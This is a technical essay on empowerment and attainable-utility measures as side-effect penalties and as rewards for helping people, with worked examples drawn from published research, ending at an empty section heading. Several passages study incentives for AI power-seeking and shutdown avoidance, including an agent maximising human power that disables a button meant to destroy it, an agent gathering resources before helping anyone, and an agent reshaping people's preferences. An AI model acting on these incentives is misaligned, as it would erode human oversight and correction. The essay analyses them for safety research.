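Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty on reductions in empowerment and found that it would miss some side effects. Suppose an agent can no longer reach a state that was reachable from the baseline, but can now reach a different one that wasn't. The number of options is the same, so empowerment may be the same too. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The sushi is gone, but the agent can manipulate the vase instead.

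In the hallway swap, if sushi and vase each account for one of two outcomes, the average absolute penalty is 1/6. A penalty that counts only decreases is half that, 1/12, and relative reachability also counts the lost state. Attainable utility does better in this example even with random rewards, provided the penalty has a separate term for each reward function.

However, random rewards do not distinguish an important swap from a trivial one. If the agent's model treats each as a different state, replacing a red mug with an otherwise identical blue mug has the same average penalty as replacing the sushi with a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight in relative reachability, and an agent could learn these weights from human feedback. That would make the mugs nearly irrelevant, but it would also bring human preferences back into a method meant to work without them.

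They also point out that an agent maximising empowerment would have a reason to take the sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it, because this keeps more states within reach. They did not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that would avoid such interference. Comparing empowerment with what it would be if the agent did nothing would remove part of this incentive, but would still miss any change that replaced some options with an equal number of others.

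### What counts as one action

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues call empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", but they give no example. Duplicate actions cannot be the problem, because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, which duplicates don't change.

The size of an action affects empowerment. On the open floor, five single-cell moves reach 61 cells. If the designer lets one action cover up to two cells, five actions reach 221 cells, and empowerment rises from 5.93 to 7.79 bits, although the robot and the floor are the same. The designer can correct for this by adjusting the horizon when every action takes the same amount of time, but this is harder when one action is a single step and another is an entire shopping trip.

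The AUP penalty also depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. Turner showed in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that dividing a plan into finer steps can raise its total penalty but never lower it. If an attainable utility rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then returns to 0.5, the penalty is 0.4 over two actions but zero if one action covers the whole sequence. Some readers thought the penalty shouldn't depend on this division, and Turner left open whether such independence was necessary.

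In the hallway, a penalty on changing the agent's abilities can give it a reason to collect new options before giving up old ones. Suppose the agent has to replace rooms A and B with C and D, and the penalty for each action is measured against doing nothing at that moment. If the agent loses A, gains C, loses B and then gains D, each step has an average penalty of 1/6 and the total is 2/3. If it gains C and D before giving up A and B, the total is 4/15.

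Both measures also depend on how finely the designer divides up outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the resolution of the observations as part of the definition of empowerment. If a robot arm can stop anywhere along a one-metre rail, and positions must be 10 centimetres apart to count as different, it has about ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits of empowerment. At one centimetre, it has about a hundred outcomes, or 6.64 bits.

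The finer division raises average attainable utility from 0.91 to 0.99 when each position has its own random reward, but changes it very little when rewards vary smoothly along the rail, because neighbouring positions are then worth nearly the same. Smooth rewards seem better for most physical tasks, but they require the designer to know which positions are similar.

### Fixed horizons and discounting

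*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also objects that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount factor. POWER has no horizon, because the discount factor gradually reduces the value of later rewards.

They prove a formula for an agent that has to pass through ℓ states without a choice before it reaches an interesting one:

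POWER now = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER on arrival.

Suppose the agent walks down a passage of ℓ steps and then chooses between two rooms. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, its normalized average optimal value is 1/2 + γ^ℓ/6. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.534 for a passage of 15 steps and 0.531 for one of 16. With a horizon of 16 steps, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit in the shorter passage, where it has just enough time to make the choice, and zero in the longer one.

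The agent's task need not set γ for auxiliary rewards, and when it doesn't, a designer still has to choose it. In the crate world of *Conservative Agency*, AUP worked best with a γ of about 0.996. Lower values made the penalty depend too much on the agent's immediate surroundings, and values closer to 1 made the auxiliary Q-values harder to learn. The 2018 version of AUP also had a fixed horizon for attainable utility and an epoch length, and Turner listed choosing them automatically as an open question.

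In a maze the agent can move through freely, a γ close to 1 acts much like a very long horizon, because every cell then has nearly the same POWER. So although discounting removes the sudden cut-off, it doesn't determine how far ahead the agent should look.

Empowerment doesn't have to use a sharp cut-off either. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, extends it to a "soft-horizon" version and studies it in the games Sokoban and Pac-Man. The method groups action sequences into strategies by how much their sets of possible future states overlap.

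A state's value can be computed from the values of neighbouring states, so repeating this update carries distant rewards back towards the agent. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* describes an exact method that computes empowerment separately for each state, without using results from its neighbours.

### Control along the way

Turner and colleagues' Appendix A compares POWER with empowerment and includes cases where no single horizon gives the right answer. In one of them, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. A small world with a hub and two rooms has this property. From the hub the agent can enter either room, and from either room it can only return to the hub. After an odd number of steps it could be in either room, so its empowerment at the hub is 1 bit. After an even number it must be back at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment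 therefore doesn't converge as the horizon grows, while POWER converges to 7/12, halfway between the hub's average reward of 1/2 and the better room's average of 2/3.

Two states can also have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control over the route. Suppose the agent first visits one of two stops and then settles in one of four final states. In the first layout, each stop leads to two of the final states, while in the second, each leads to all four. In both layouts, empowerment at the start is 1 bit for one step and 2 bits for any longer horizon. But if a reward function favours the left stop and the far-right final state, an agent in the first layout has to give up one of them.

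With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.771 in the first layout and 0.787 in the second. This small difference disappears as γ approaches 1, because both values approach 4/5. The objection therefore matters little in practice for a far-sighted agent in this example.

A stronger example comes from Turner and colleagues' related criticism that reachability measures don't distinguish between states an agent can stay in and states it can only pass through. In the earlier three-exit world, the agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it must step back from the upper state immediately. In both rooms, it can be in either state after any number of steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. POWER for a far-sighted agent is 2/3 in the right-hand room and 7/12 in the left-hand room.

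Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could adapt empowerment to these cases, perhaps by measuring control over the whole sequence of states. The layout with eight routes would then score 3 bits and the other would score 2. But this change brings back the problem of the notebook, because it gives 11.61 bits on the open floor even without a bystander. Whether a route should count as an outcome depends on what the agent might want from it.

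Turner concludes in his thesis that POWER "seems better" than empowerment as a measure of power. The examples support this for an agent that wants to maximise a discounted reward, the setting POWER comes from. They are weaker evidence about AUP, which tracks particular reward functions instead of averaging over all of them. All the examples involve positions and routes, so they don't show which measure responds better to money or tools.

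### Options that don't matter, or that nobody can find

Adding a meaningless option can reduce an AUP penalty that uses random rewards. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors, and losing one has an average penalty of 1/6. If the agent can also set a dial with 100 positions before it enters, losing a door leaves 100 of the 200 combinations of door and setting. The average penalty falls to 0.005, because the best reward among the remaining combinations is almost always close to the best among all 200. Losing a door reduces empowerment by 1 bit with or without the dial.

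In this case empowerment is the more reliable measure. If the auxiliary rewards depended only on the room, the penalty would stay at 1/6, but whoever chose those rewards would have to know that the dial was irrelevant.

The number of auxiliary functions matters as well. If an action removes half of the agent's options, each random function's highest-valued option has an even chance of being removed, and the chance that all five of a set of five keep theirs is 1 in 32. If the action removes only one option in 100, the chance that at least one of 30 random functions is affected in this way is 26%. The first case may help explain why Turner and colleagues needed only five functions in the crate world, where pushing the crate into the corner made many states unreachable at once. They suggest that the values of different reward functions are correlated.

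The auxiliary functions Turner proposed in 2018 would measure very different things. For a robot on a factory floor, he conjectured that functions moderately related to work such as cleaning and stacking pallets would make it move carefully. He also considered using a single function that gives 1 whenever the agent has not been deactivated, which he saw as measuring power directly. In the hallway, this function would have the same value whether the agent took the key, pulled the lever or let a door slam, because the agent stays on in every room. The function could still discourage an agent from resisting shutdown.

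Both measures also count options that an agent has no realistic way of finding. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win but it seems wrong to credit a buyer with the power to win. In their example, one state has an enormous number of actions, half leading to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, two rare outcomes can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to a third outcome.

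Exact empowerment is higher in the second state, at 1.58 bits against 1, and so is POWER with uniform rewards, at 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that had learned by trial and error would almost certainly have missed both rare actions. For that agent, the second state would have an empowerment of 0 bits and a POWER of 1/2. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows, so that an agent can also gain power by learning. Taking the maximum in empowerment only over sequences the agent has tried would have a similar effect.

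The table summarizes the cases. Unless otherwise noted, attainable utility uses independent uniform rewards over states, with γ near 1 and no scaling.

| Case | Empowerment | Attainable utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms become four | +1 bit | Penalty 0.133 | Both register a gain, and the sign decides whether the agent wants it |
| Two rooms swapped for two others | No change | Penalty 0.267 | AUP is better, because it tracks each reward function separately |
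| 100 rooms become 200 | +1 bit | Penalty 0.005 | AUP deters little, but the result depends on the reward distribution |
| 10% error between two rooms | Keeps 53% | Gain from control keeps 80% | Empowerment is more sensitive to small errors |
| Button for a million houses, or for one lamp | +1 bit for each | +0.167 for each | Same fault, but suitable auxiliary rewards can correct it |
| Bystander records two otherwise useless actions | +1 bit | +0.167 | Same fault, which leaving out the notebook corrects in both |
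| Coarse or fine actions | Changes the reach of a fixed horizon | Finer steps can raise the total penalty | Both depend on the encoding |
| A choice moves just beyond a 16-step horizon | Falls from 1 bit to 0 | POWER falls from 0.534 to 0.531 at γ = 0.9 | Discounting is smoother, but someone has to choose γ |
| The agent can stay in both states, or in only one | 1 bit for each | POWER is 0.667 or 0.583 | POWER is better |
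| A useless dial, then the loss of a door | −1 bit | Penalty 0.005 instead of 0.167 | Empowerment is better, unless the auxiliary rewards ignore the dial |
| Outcomes that need an almost unfindable action | Counts them | Counts them | Same fault, unless the calculation uses only what the agent knows |

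## Penalising empowerment and rewarding attainable utility

One proposal subtracts empowerment from an agent's reward instead of adding it, and another adds attainable utility instead of using it in a penalty. Comparing them with the usual versions shows how much of the agent's tendency to gather resources depends on whether a measure is rewarded or penalised, and how much depends on the measure itself.

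### Subtracting empowerment

Most side-effect penalties apply when an agent does damage. Amodei and colleagues also wanted to discourage an agent from getting into a position where it could easily do damage. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it would never have used the water there. They called this approach "penalize influence" and suggested empowerment as the measure of influence.

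Suppose the bucket gives the robot one extra choice, to wet the electronics or leave them dry, which adds 1 bit. If the penalty is 0.1 per bit per step and the robot works in the room for ten steps, bringing the bucket reduces its total reward by 1, ignoring discounting. The robot leaves the bucket outside unless having water nearby adds more than 1 to its reward. It would leave a key or a password behind for the same reason, since those also give it extra choices.

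By the same arithmetic, the penalty also rewards destruction. A robot working beside a vase can break it or leave it intact, a choice also worth 1 bit. If the robot breaks the vase at the start and can do nothing interesting with the pieces, it reduces its total penalty over the ten steps by about 1. Amodei and colleagues warned of this perverse incentive for an agent to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

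The robot could reduce its penalty even further by switching itself off, because an agent that can affect nothing has zero empowerment. Turner writes in his thesis that an agent should have an incentive to accept shutdown but none to shut itself down. A plain empowerment penalty gives it a reason to do both once its task is finished. The penalty can also hinder the task, since a robot that has to move a box needs influence over the box. If empowerment is measured over five steps, the robot could avoid the penalty by keeping its tools six steps away.

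### Subtracting only part of it

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) suggests minimising only the "destructive" component of empowerment, for example the mutual information between the agent's actions and the change in value from the current state to the future one. Suppose a robot can step into any of four cells or smash a vase. Its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but its actions can have only two effects on value, no change or the loss of a vase, so the destructive component is 1 bit. The robot could acquire any number of harmless tools without raising the destructive component.

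If the designer takes the maximum over possible actions, as empowerment does, the perverse incentive remains, because smashing the vase still reduces this component to zero. If the designer instead uses the actions the robot actually takes, a robot that always smashes the vase also scores zero, because its behaviour never varies. Leike and colleagues discussed the idea in only one sentence and said it needed more research.

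Another option, which Krakovna and colleagues considered, is to penalise only reductions in empowerment:

penalty = max(0, empowerment of the baseline state − empowerment of the current state).

The robot now receives a 1-bit penalty for smashing the vase, so it no longer has a reason to do so. But it receives no penalty for bringing in the bucket, so the penalty no longer discourages it from gaining influence. As with decrease-only AUP, the agent can gather any amount of resources without being penalised.

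Gathering can even help the agent hide damage. Empowerment is a single number, so if a robot picks up a key, which adds 1 bit, and then smashes a vase, which removes 1 bit, its empowerment is the same as in a baseline where it never acted. The penalty misses a swap of sushi for a vase for the same reason. A stepwise baseline would catch the smashing because it compares that action with doing nothing at that point, which would leave the robot with both the key and the vase.

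### Adding attainable utility

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the idea that damage matters because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Krakovna explained in an interview with AXRP (2021) that if nobody were going to use a room again, it wouldn't matter whether the vase in it was broken. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reward for being able to complete future tasks:

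auxiliary reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal, and β is a weight. Every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any step. The sum is the agent's average attainable utility over the possible future tasks, so the formula rewards the agent for the quantity that AUP is designed to keep steady.

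For example, an agent has just finished a task in a sushi restaurant. Three future tasks are equally likely: putting flowers in a vase, going to the window and plating a dish of sushi. A customer will eat the sushi unless the agent takes it off the conveyor belt. With γ = 0.9, a goal two steps away is worth 0.81 and a goal three steps away is worth 0.73.

| What the agent did | Flowers | Window | Sushi | Average | Average with the filter |
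|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left everything alone | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Took the sushi | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Broke the vase | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Without the filter, breaking the vase lowers the average by 0.27, as intended, but taking the customer's sushi raises it by 0.27. The agent doesn't need the sushi for its current task and takes it only to keep a future task possible.

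Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere in this way if, with no task reward, some policy would earn it more auxiliary reward than the default of doing nothing. In their simplest example, the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent holds it in the first. At γ = 0.99, the agent holds it there unless the goal in the later state is at least 100 times as likely as the goal in the earlier one.

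The unfiltered reward also encourages ordinary resource gathering. Suppose the world has 1,000 states and the agent can reach 100 of them. Ignoring discounting, a tool that doubles this to 200 adds 0.1β to the auxiliary reward when the task ends, and a second tool that doubles it again to 400 adds 0.2β. Each tool adds 1 bit of empowerment, so in this example rewarding attainable utility gives a stronger incentive to keep gathering than rewarding empowerment does.

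### Filtering out tasks that would have disappeared anyway

To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with the imaginary idle agent described earlier, and pay for a future task only once both have reached its goal. If the agent needs n steps and the idle agent needs m, the task is worth

γ^max(n, m) = min(γⁿ, γᵐ).

In the restaurant, suppose the idle agent is three steps from the flowers and two from the window. It cannot plate the sushi, because the customer has eaten it, so the sushi task is worth nothing whether or not the agent takes the dish (see the last column of the table). More generally, in a world without randomness, the agent can never earn more than it would by doing nothing, because the idle agent's value is an upper limit for every task.

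Because of this cap, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which deducts max(0, γᵐ − γⁿ) for each state. That deduction equals γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ), and the agent cannot influence γᵐ, so maximising the capped reward also minimises the penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes both the future-task method and AUP as protecting the agent's own options through an auxiliary reward, although the future-task method adds a term where AUP subtracts one.

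With the cap, skates increase the agent's reward only if its task has left it further from some goal than an idle agent would be, and only until it has caught up. The cap doesn't penalise extra speed, so the agent can take the skates without penalty if they help with its current task.

The choice of reference matters as much as the cap. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar cap for other agents' prospects, but takes the starting state as the reference. In the restaurant, this cap would not filter out the sushi task, because the sushi was still on the belt at the start.

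### What the future-task agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in five small worlds. Most of the agents estimated the reward from a sample of ten possible future tasks. The researchers used the largest β that still let the agent complete its current task or, in the neural-network version, earn at least 90% of the task reward. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, where an unwanted act is taking the sushi in the first world and causing damage in the others.

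| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

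The exact method ran out of memory in the three-box world. Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed in the box worlds, as did the cruder measure that relative reachability replaced. In the sushi world, the agent given this reward avoided taking the dish, but only because the reward never varied. Nothing the agent did could restore the starting position.

The filter made a difference only in the sushi world. Of the five worlds, this one comes closest to testing resource gathering, because the unfiltered agent took a dish that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. An agent with no auxiliary reward left the dish alone, so the added reward for attainable utility caused the unfiltered agent to take it. The other worlds tested whether the agent kept the options it had, and none offered a tool that would have given it new ones.

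The filter is less reliable when events are random. Suppose a person enters a room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. If the agent's world and the idle agent's world are independent random draws, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By stopping the person, the agent raises this to 0.9, so it still has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same random events in both worlds, so that the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but they did not see how to do it in the real world.

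### Preparing for a correction

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, arrive at a reward for attainable utility by analysing the game from Turner's thesis, in which a person reveals the true reward function R only after a delay. If the person does so with probability p at each step, the agent's best policy until then is the one that maximises

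R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages run over the reward functions the agent considers possible, and V is the attainable utility of each.

The second term rewards the agent for increasing E[V] as well as for preserving it. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the key that turned two available rooms into four raises E[V] by about 13, which adds about 0.13 per step. If every state has the same average reward, as with independent uniform rewards, the first term is the same for every policy, so the agent's best policy is to have as much POWER as possible when the correction arrives.

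Turner and colleagues warn that having an agent maximise its own POWER may be a bad idea, because the agent might prevent people from correcting it or go too far away for them to reach. Their model excludes both dangers by assuming that the correction arrives whatever the agent does, so the derivation explains why an agent should keep its options open for the people it serves but leaves out the main reason to stop it from acquiring more POWER.

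They also show that the same policy is optimal when the agent loses reward for having less attainable utility than an inactive agent would have. This resembles AUP's penalty with an inaction baseline, but it doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so an agent with more attainable utility than the inactive one receives a bonus, and the "penalty" doesn't discourage gathering resources.

AUP itself did fairly well by that standard in two grid worlds, where the agent received its true goal at step ten. On 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent outscored an ordinary agent 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in the world where it had to avoid a person.

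### Both measures with both signs

The table compares the incentives each measure creates as a reward and as a penalty, leaving aside the task reward. Both rewards use the full level of the measure, without a filter. The empowerment penalty also uses the full level, but the attainable-utility penalty uses the absolute change, as in AUP.

| Measure | Added to the reward | Subtracted from the reward |
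|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Gain options: encouraged. Keep them: encouraged. Destroy them: discouraged. | Gain options: discouraged. Keep them: discouraged. Destroy them: encouraged. |
| Attainable utility | Gain options: encouraged. Keep them: encouraged. Destroy them: discouraged. | Gain options: discouraged. Keep them: encouraged. Destroy them: discouraged. |

The two penalties differ because of the absolute value. If a designer subtracted the average attainable utility itself, the agent would have the same reason to smash the vase as one with an empowerment penalty. If the designer penalised absolute changes in empowerment, the agent would have AUP's incentives, except when it swapped one set of options for another of equal size.

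Turner and colleagues tried removing the absolute value from AUP in their two grid worlds. Without it, their formula deducts reward for gains in attainable utility and adds reward for losses. At their settings, lowering the average auxiliary value from 250 to 247.5 would add as much reward as about six steps at the goal, so the agent should have had a strong incentive to push the crate into the corner. Instead, it followed the same policies as the ordinary AUP agent, and the paper does not explain why. Because this result is hard to reconcile with the formula, and neither world contained anything to gather, it is weak evidence that designers can do without the absolute value.

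## Measuring the options of people instead of the agent's own

In most of the methods so far, the agent measures its own options. A designer can instead calculate empowerment or attainable utility for a person the agent affects. The agent is then rewarded when that person can do more, or penalised when they can do less. It gets no reward for picking up a key unless the key opens a door for the person. The agent may still have a reason to collect keys, because a person can often do more when their assistant is well equipped.

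### Clearing the way without knowing the goal

Many assistive systems try to guess what a person wants and then help with that. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward instead:

reward = original reward + c × human empowerment.

The original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the bonus. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two of the other three lead to the same place, so the robot needs to open only two doors to give the person every available option.

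The test used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which cell the person wants to reach. It estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 runs, counting the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. The comparison assistant infers the goal from the person's moves. The average number of steps excludes failed runs.

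| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises human empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no more evidence about the person's goal. The empowerment assistant always freed the person but took longer, because it made room in every direction.

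Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. Empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so they used the variance of the lander's final position over ten random runs instead. Players landed successfully in 17% of attempts with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that received this variance as a bonus. When c was too high, the copilot ignored the player and hovered.

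Because the player and the copilot steer the same lander, the bonus measures what the lander can do, regardless of who is in control. A copilot rewarded for its own empowerment would have hovered for the same reason. When an agent and a person act through the same body, rewarding the person's empowerment differs little from rewarding the agent's own.

### What empowerment implies about reward

An assistant that gives people options they never wanted may not be helping them. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tried to connect having more options with being helped by proving a link between a person's empowerment and the reward that person can expect.

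They use effective empowerment, the on-policy measure that Song and colleagues later estimated for language-model agents, and apply it to the person's actions. At each step, the assistant's reward is an estimate of

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)].

If the person's action made the later state four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits. Neural networks estimate both probabilities with the recognition method that Song and colleagues also used. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

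The theorem states that

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where e is 2.72 and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. The average runs over many possible reward functions, and the proof scales it to lie between 0 and 1. For β = 10, an effective empowerment of 1 nat implies an average reward of at least 0.27, and 4 nats imply at least 0.54.

The proof assumes that the person picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, that the possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, that every state remains reachable, and that the discount factor is close to 1. The even spread plays the same role as the reward distribution in POWER. The theorem therefore concerns an average over imaginary people with every possible goal, whereas a real person has only some of those goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of a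 family that has a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might hinder them from having the child.

The inequality also gives only a minimum for the average reward. At β = 10, an assistant that raises effective empowerment from 1 nat to 2 raises this minimum from 0.27 to 0.38, but the average reward could still fall from 0.8 to 0.6 without contradicting the theorem.

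The proof relies on a discount factor close to 1, which raises another difficulty. If every state is reachable, the direct effect of any single action on the distant future then becomes negligible, but the action still predicts the later state because the same goal produced both. The quantity is therefore closer to how much people's actions reveal about their goals than to how many futures they could bring about.

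The experiments give more practical support. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a simulated cook worked with an assistant in three kitchens. Teams with the new assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 when the assistant acted at random. The AvE method scored below random in all three. In one run, the new assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the cook's choice instead of filling a different pot that was nearly full. The simulated cooks copied human play, but no real people took part.

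### Letting programmers make the decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants, which often write a long block of code that is right at first and then goes wrong. They reasoned that a programmer has little empowerment while typing boilerplate, because the next line is predictable, so the assistant should write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

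The Empower method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^−η and trains the assistant to produce exactly that continuation. The required probability is about 80% when η = 0.32 and 6.25% when η = 4.

The assistants were trained on attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems and tested on 554 new problems. Another language model simulated the programmer, whose success rate was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with a baseline trained on ordinary excerpts of the same code.

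In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the Empower assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments, per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. They then deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.9 with the untrained model. However, the Empower assistant made fewer suggestions, and they were only about half as long, so people may have preferred it just because it suggested less text.

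The method also differs from maximising empowerment. It relies on an action's effective empowerment never exceeding its entropy, which means that predictable text must have low empowerment. But unpredictable text can have low empowerment too, as when a variable's name is hard to guess but the choice affects almost nothing. The assistant learns only to continue text, not to plan ways to improve the programmer's situation, so it has no reason to acquire anything. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that plans ahead to maximise human empowerment would behave.

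### Counting the goals that people can attain

Heitzig and Potham object to channel capacity itself. It counts the outcomes a person's actions can distinguish, whereas they understand power as the ability to attain goals. It also counts options that people are too confused to use, and it provides no rule for weighing one person's power against another's. Their *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a replacement, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a revised version from axioms.

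A goal g is any set of states a person might want the world to be in. Let C(g) be the discounted probability that the person reaches one of those states, given how someone with that goal would behave and what the agent would do. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The agent never needs to know which one the person actually has. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment.

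The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliability count. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while a person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. The two levers that light the wrong lamp one time in ten score log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits if the lamps are the only goals and we ignore discounting, compared with 0.53 bits under empowerment.

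Human error changes what a helpful agent should do. Suppose people choose from a menu and are more likely to make a mistake the longer it is. An agent that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items. Heitzig and Potham's agent would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β again measures how reliably people choose. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 items.

The next formula combines the power of several people:

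P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P falls to −0.09, although the total is the same. Taking away one person's last bit can raise P only if more than 2^ξ − 1 others benefit, assuming they start with 1 bit each. A similar calculation over time and over uncertain futures gives extra weight to bad periods and bad outcomes. The agent then favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top one, in case the measure has left out something important.

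An agent with this objective would usually split resources equally among people. It would concentrate them only if extra resources increased a person's power at a sharply rising rate.

### Gathering on somebody else's behalf

These formulas don't include the agent's own power, but it can still matter. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent, and write that methods focused on helping people do not pose this risk. Heitzig and Potham are less confident. They expect an agent maximising human power to protect itself, because people who rely on it would lose power if it disappeared. For most settings of their toy model, the agent disables a button that would destroy it. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects people to press the button too often or to lose too much while it is paused.

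Heitzig and Potham also describe what they call inadvertent power seeking. An agent that does research for people and reports everything it finds may gain more power than those people do, because it may be the only one able to understand some of the results. They doubt that this is necessarily a problem if human power rises too, but this is a hypothesis they have not tested.

Heitzig and Potham's formula also does little to determine who should hold a resource. C(g) depends on what the agent would do, so a tool that the agent owns and always lends on request counts as much as one that the person owns. Suppose four goals each require a tool. The person's power is 2 bits whether the person or such an agent owns the tools. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it might malfunction. If it assumes a 10% chance that it will refuse to lend anything, the tools it owns give the person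 only log₂(4 × 0.81) = 1.70 bits, and the agent gains 0.30 bits by handing them over.

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the strongest case for the approach. Instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly any long-term goal, is usually a reason to worry about AI. Cannell argues that it also means an AI that maximised humanity's empowerment would serve people's goals without having to learn them.

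Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, raised two objections. One is that the agent might gather resources for itself first so that it could empower people more effectively later. Whether it does so depends on its discount factor, γ. Suppose the agent can either give a person 1 bit of empowerment per step from now on, or gather tools for 50 steps and then give the person 3 bits per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 100 and 182, so it gathers first. At γ = 0.95, they are 20 and 4.6, so it helps at once. The patience an agent needs to plan for people's long-term interests also makes it worthwhile to gather resources before helping anyone.

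The objective does limit where the agent gets those resources. If it takes tools from the people whose empowerment it maximises, its score falls while they lack those tools, and Heitzig and Potham's inequality aversion would increase the loss. But a patient agent could accept that loss for a larger gain later. People would then have to trust that an agent with most of the resources was still pursuing the right objective, when they were least able to correct it.

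The other objection is that the agent might change people so that they want more power. How much the agent would gain from this depends on the measure. Suppose a person can have tea or coffee and chooses tea nine times in ten. Their effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, and an agent that persuaded them to choose each equally often would raise it to 1 bit without adding an option. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because it ignores what the person tends to choose. But ordinary empowerment would fall if the person gave away their savings, so an agent maximising their future empowerment would have a reason to talk them out of giving the money away.

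Heitzig and Potham's sum gives every possible goal the same weight, so their agent gains nothing directly by replacing one goal with another. They acknowledge, however, that it might mislead people into being too optimistic about each other. If everyone would cooperate only when they expected others to, this false optimism could help them all attain more of their goals.

### People the agent isn't helping

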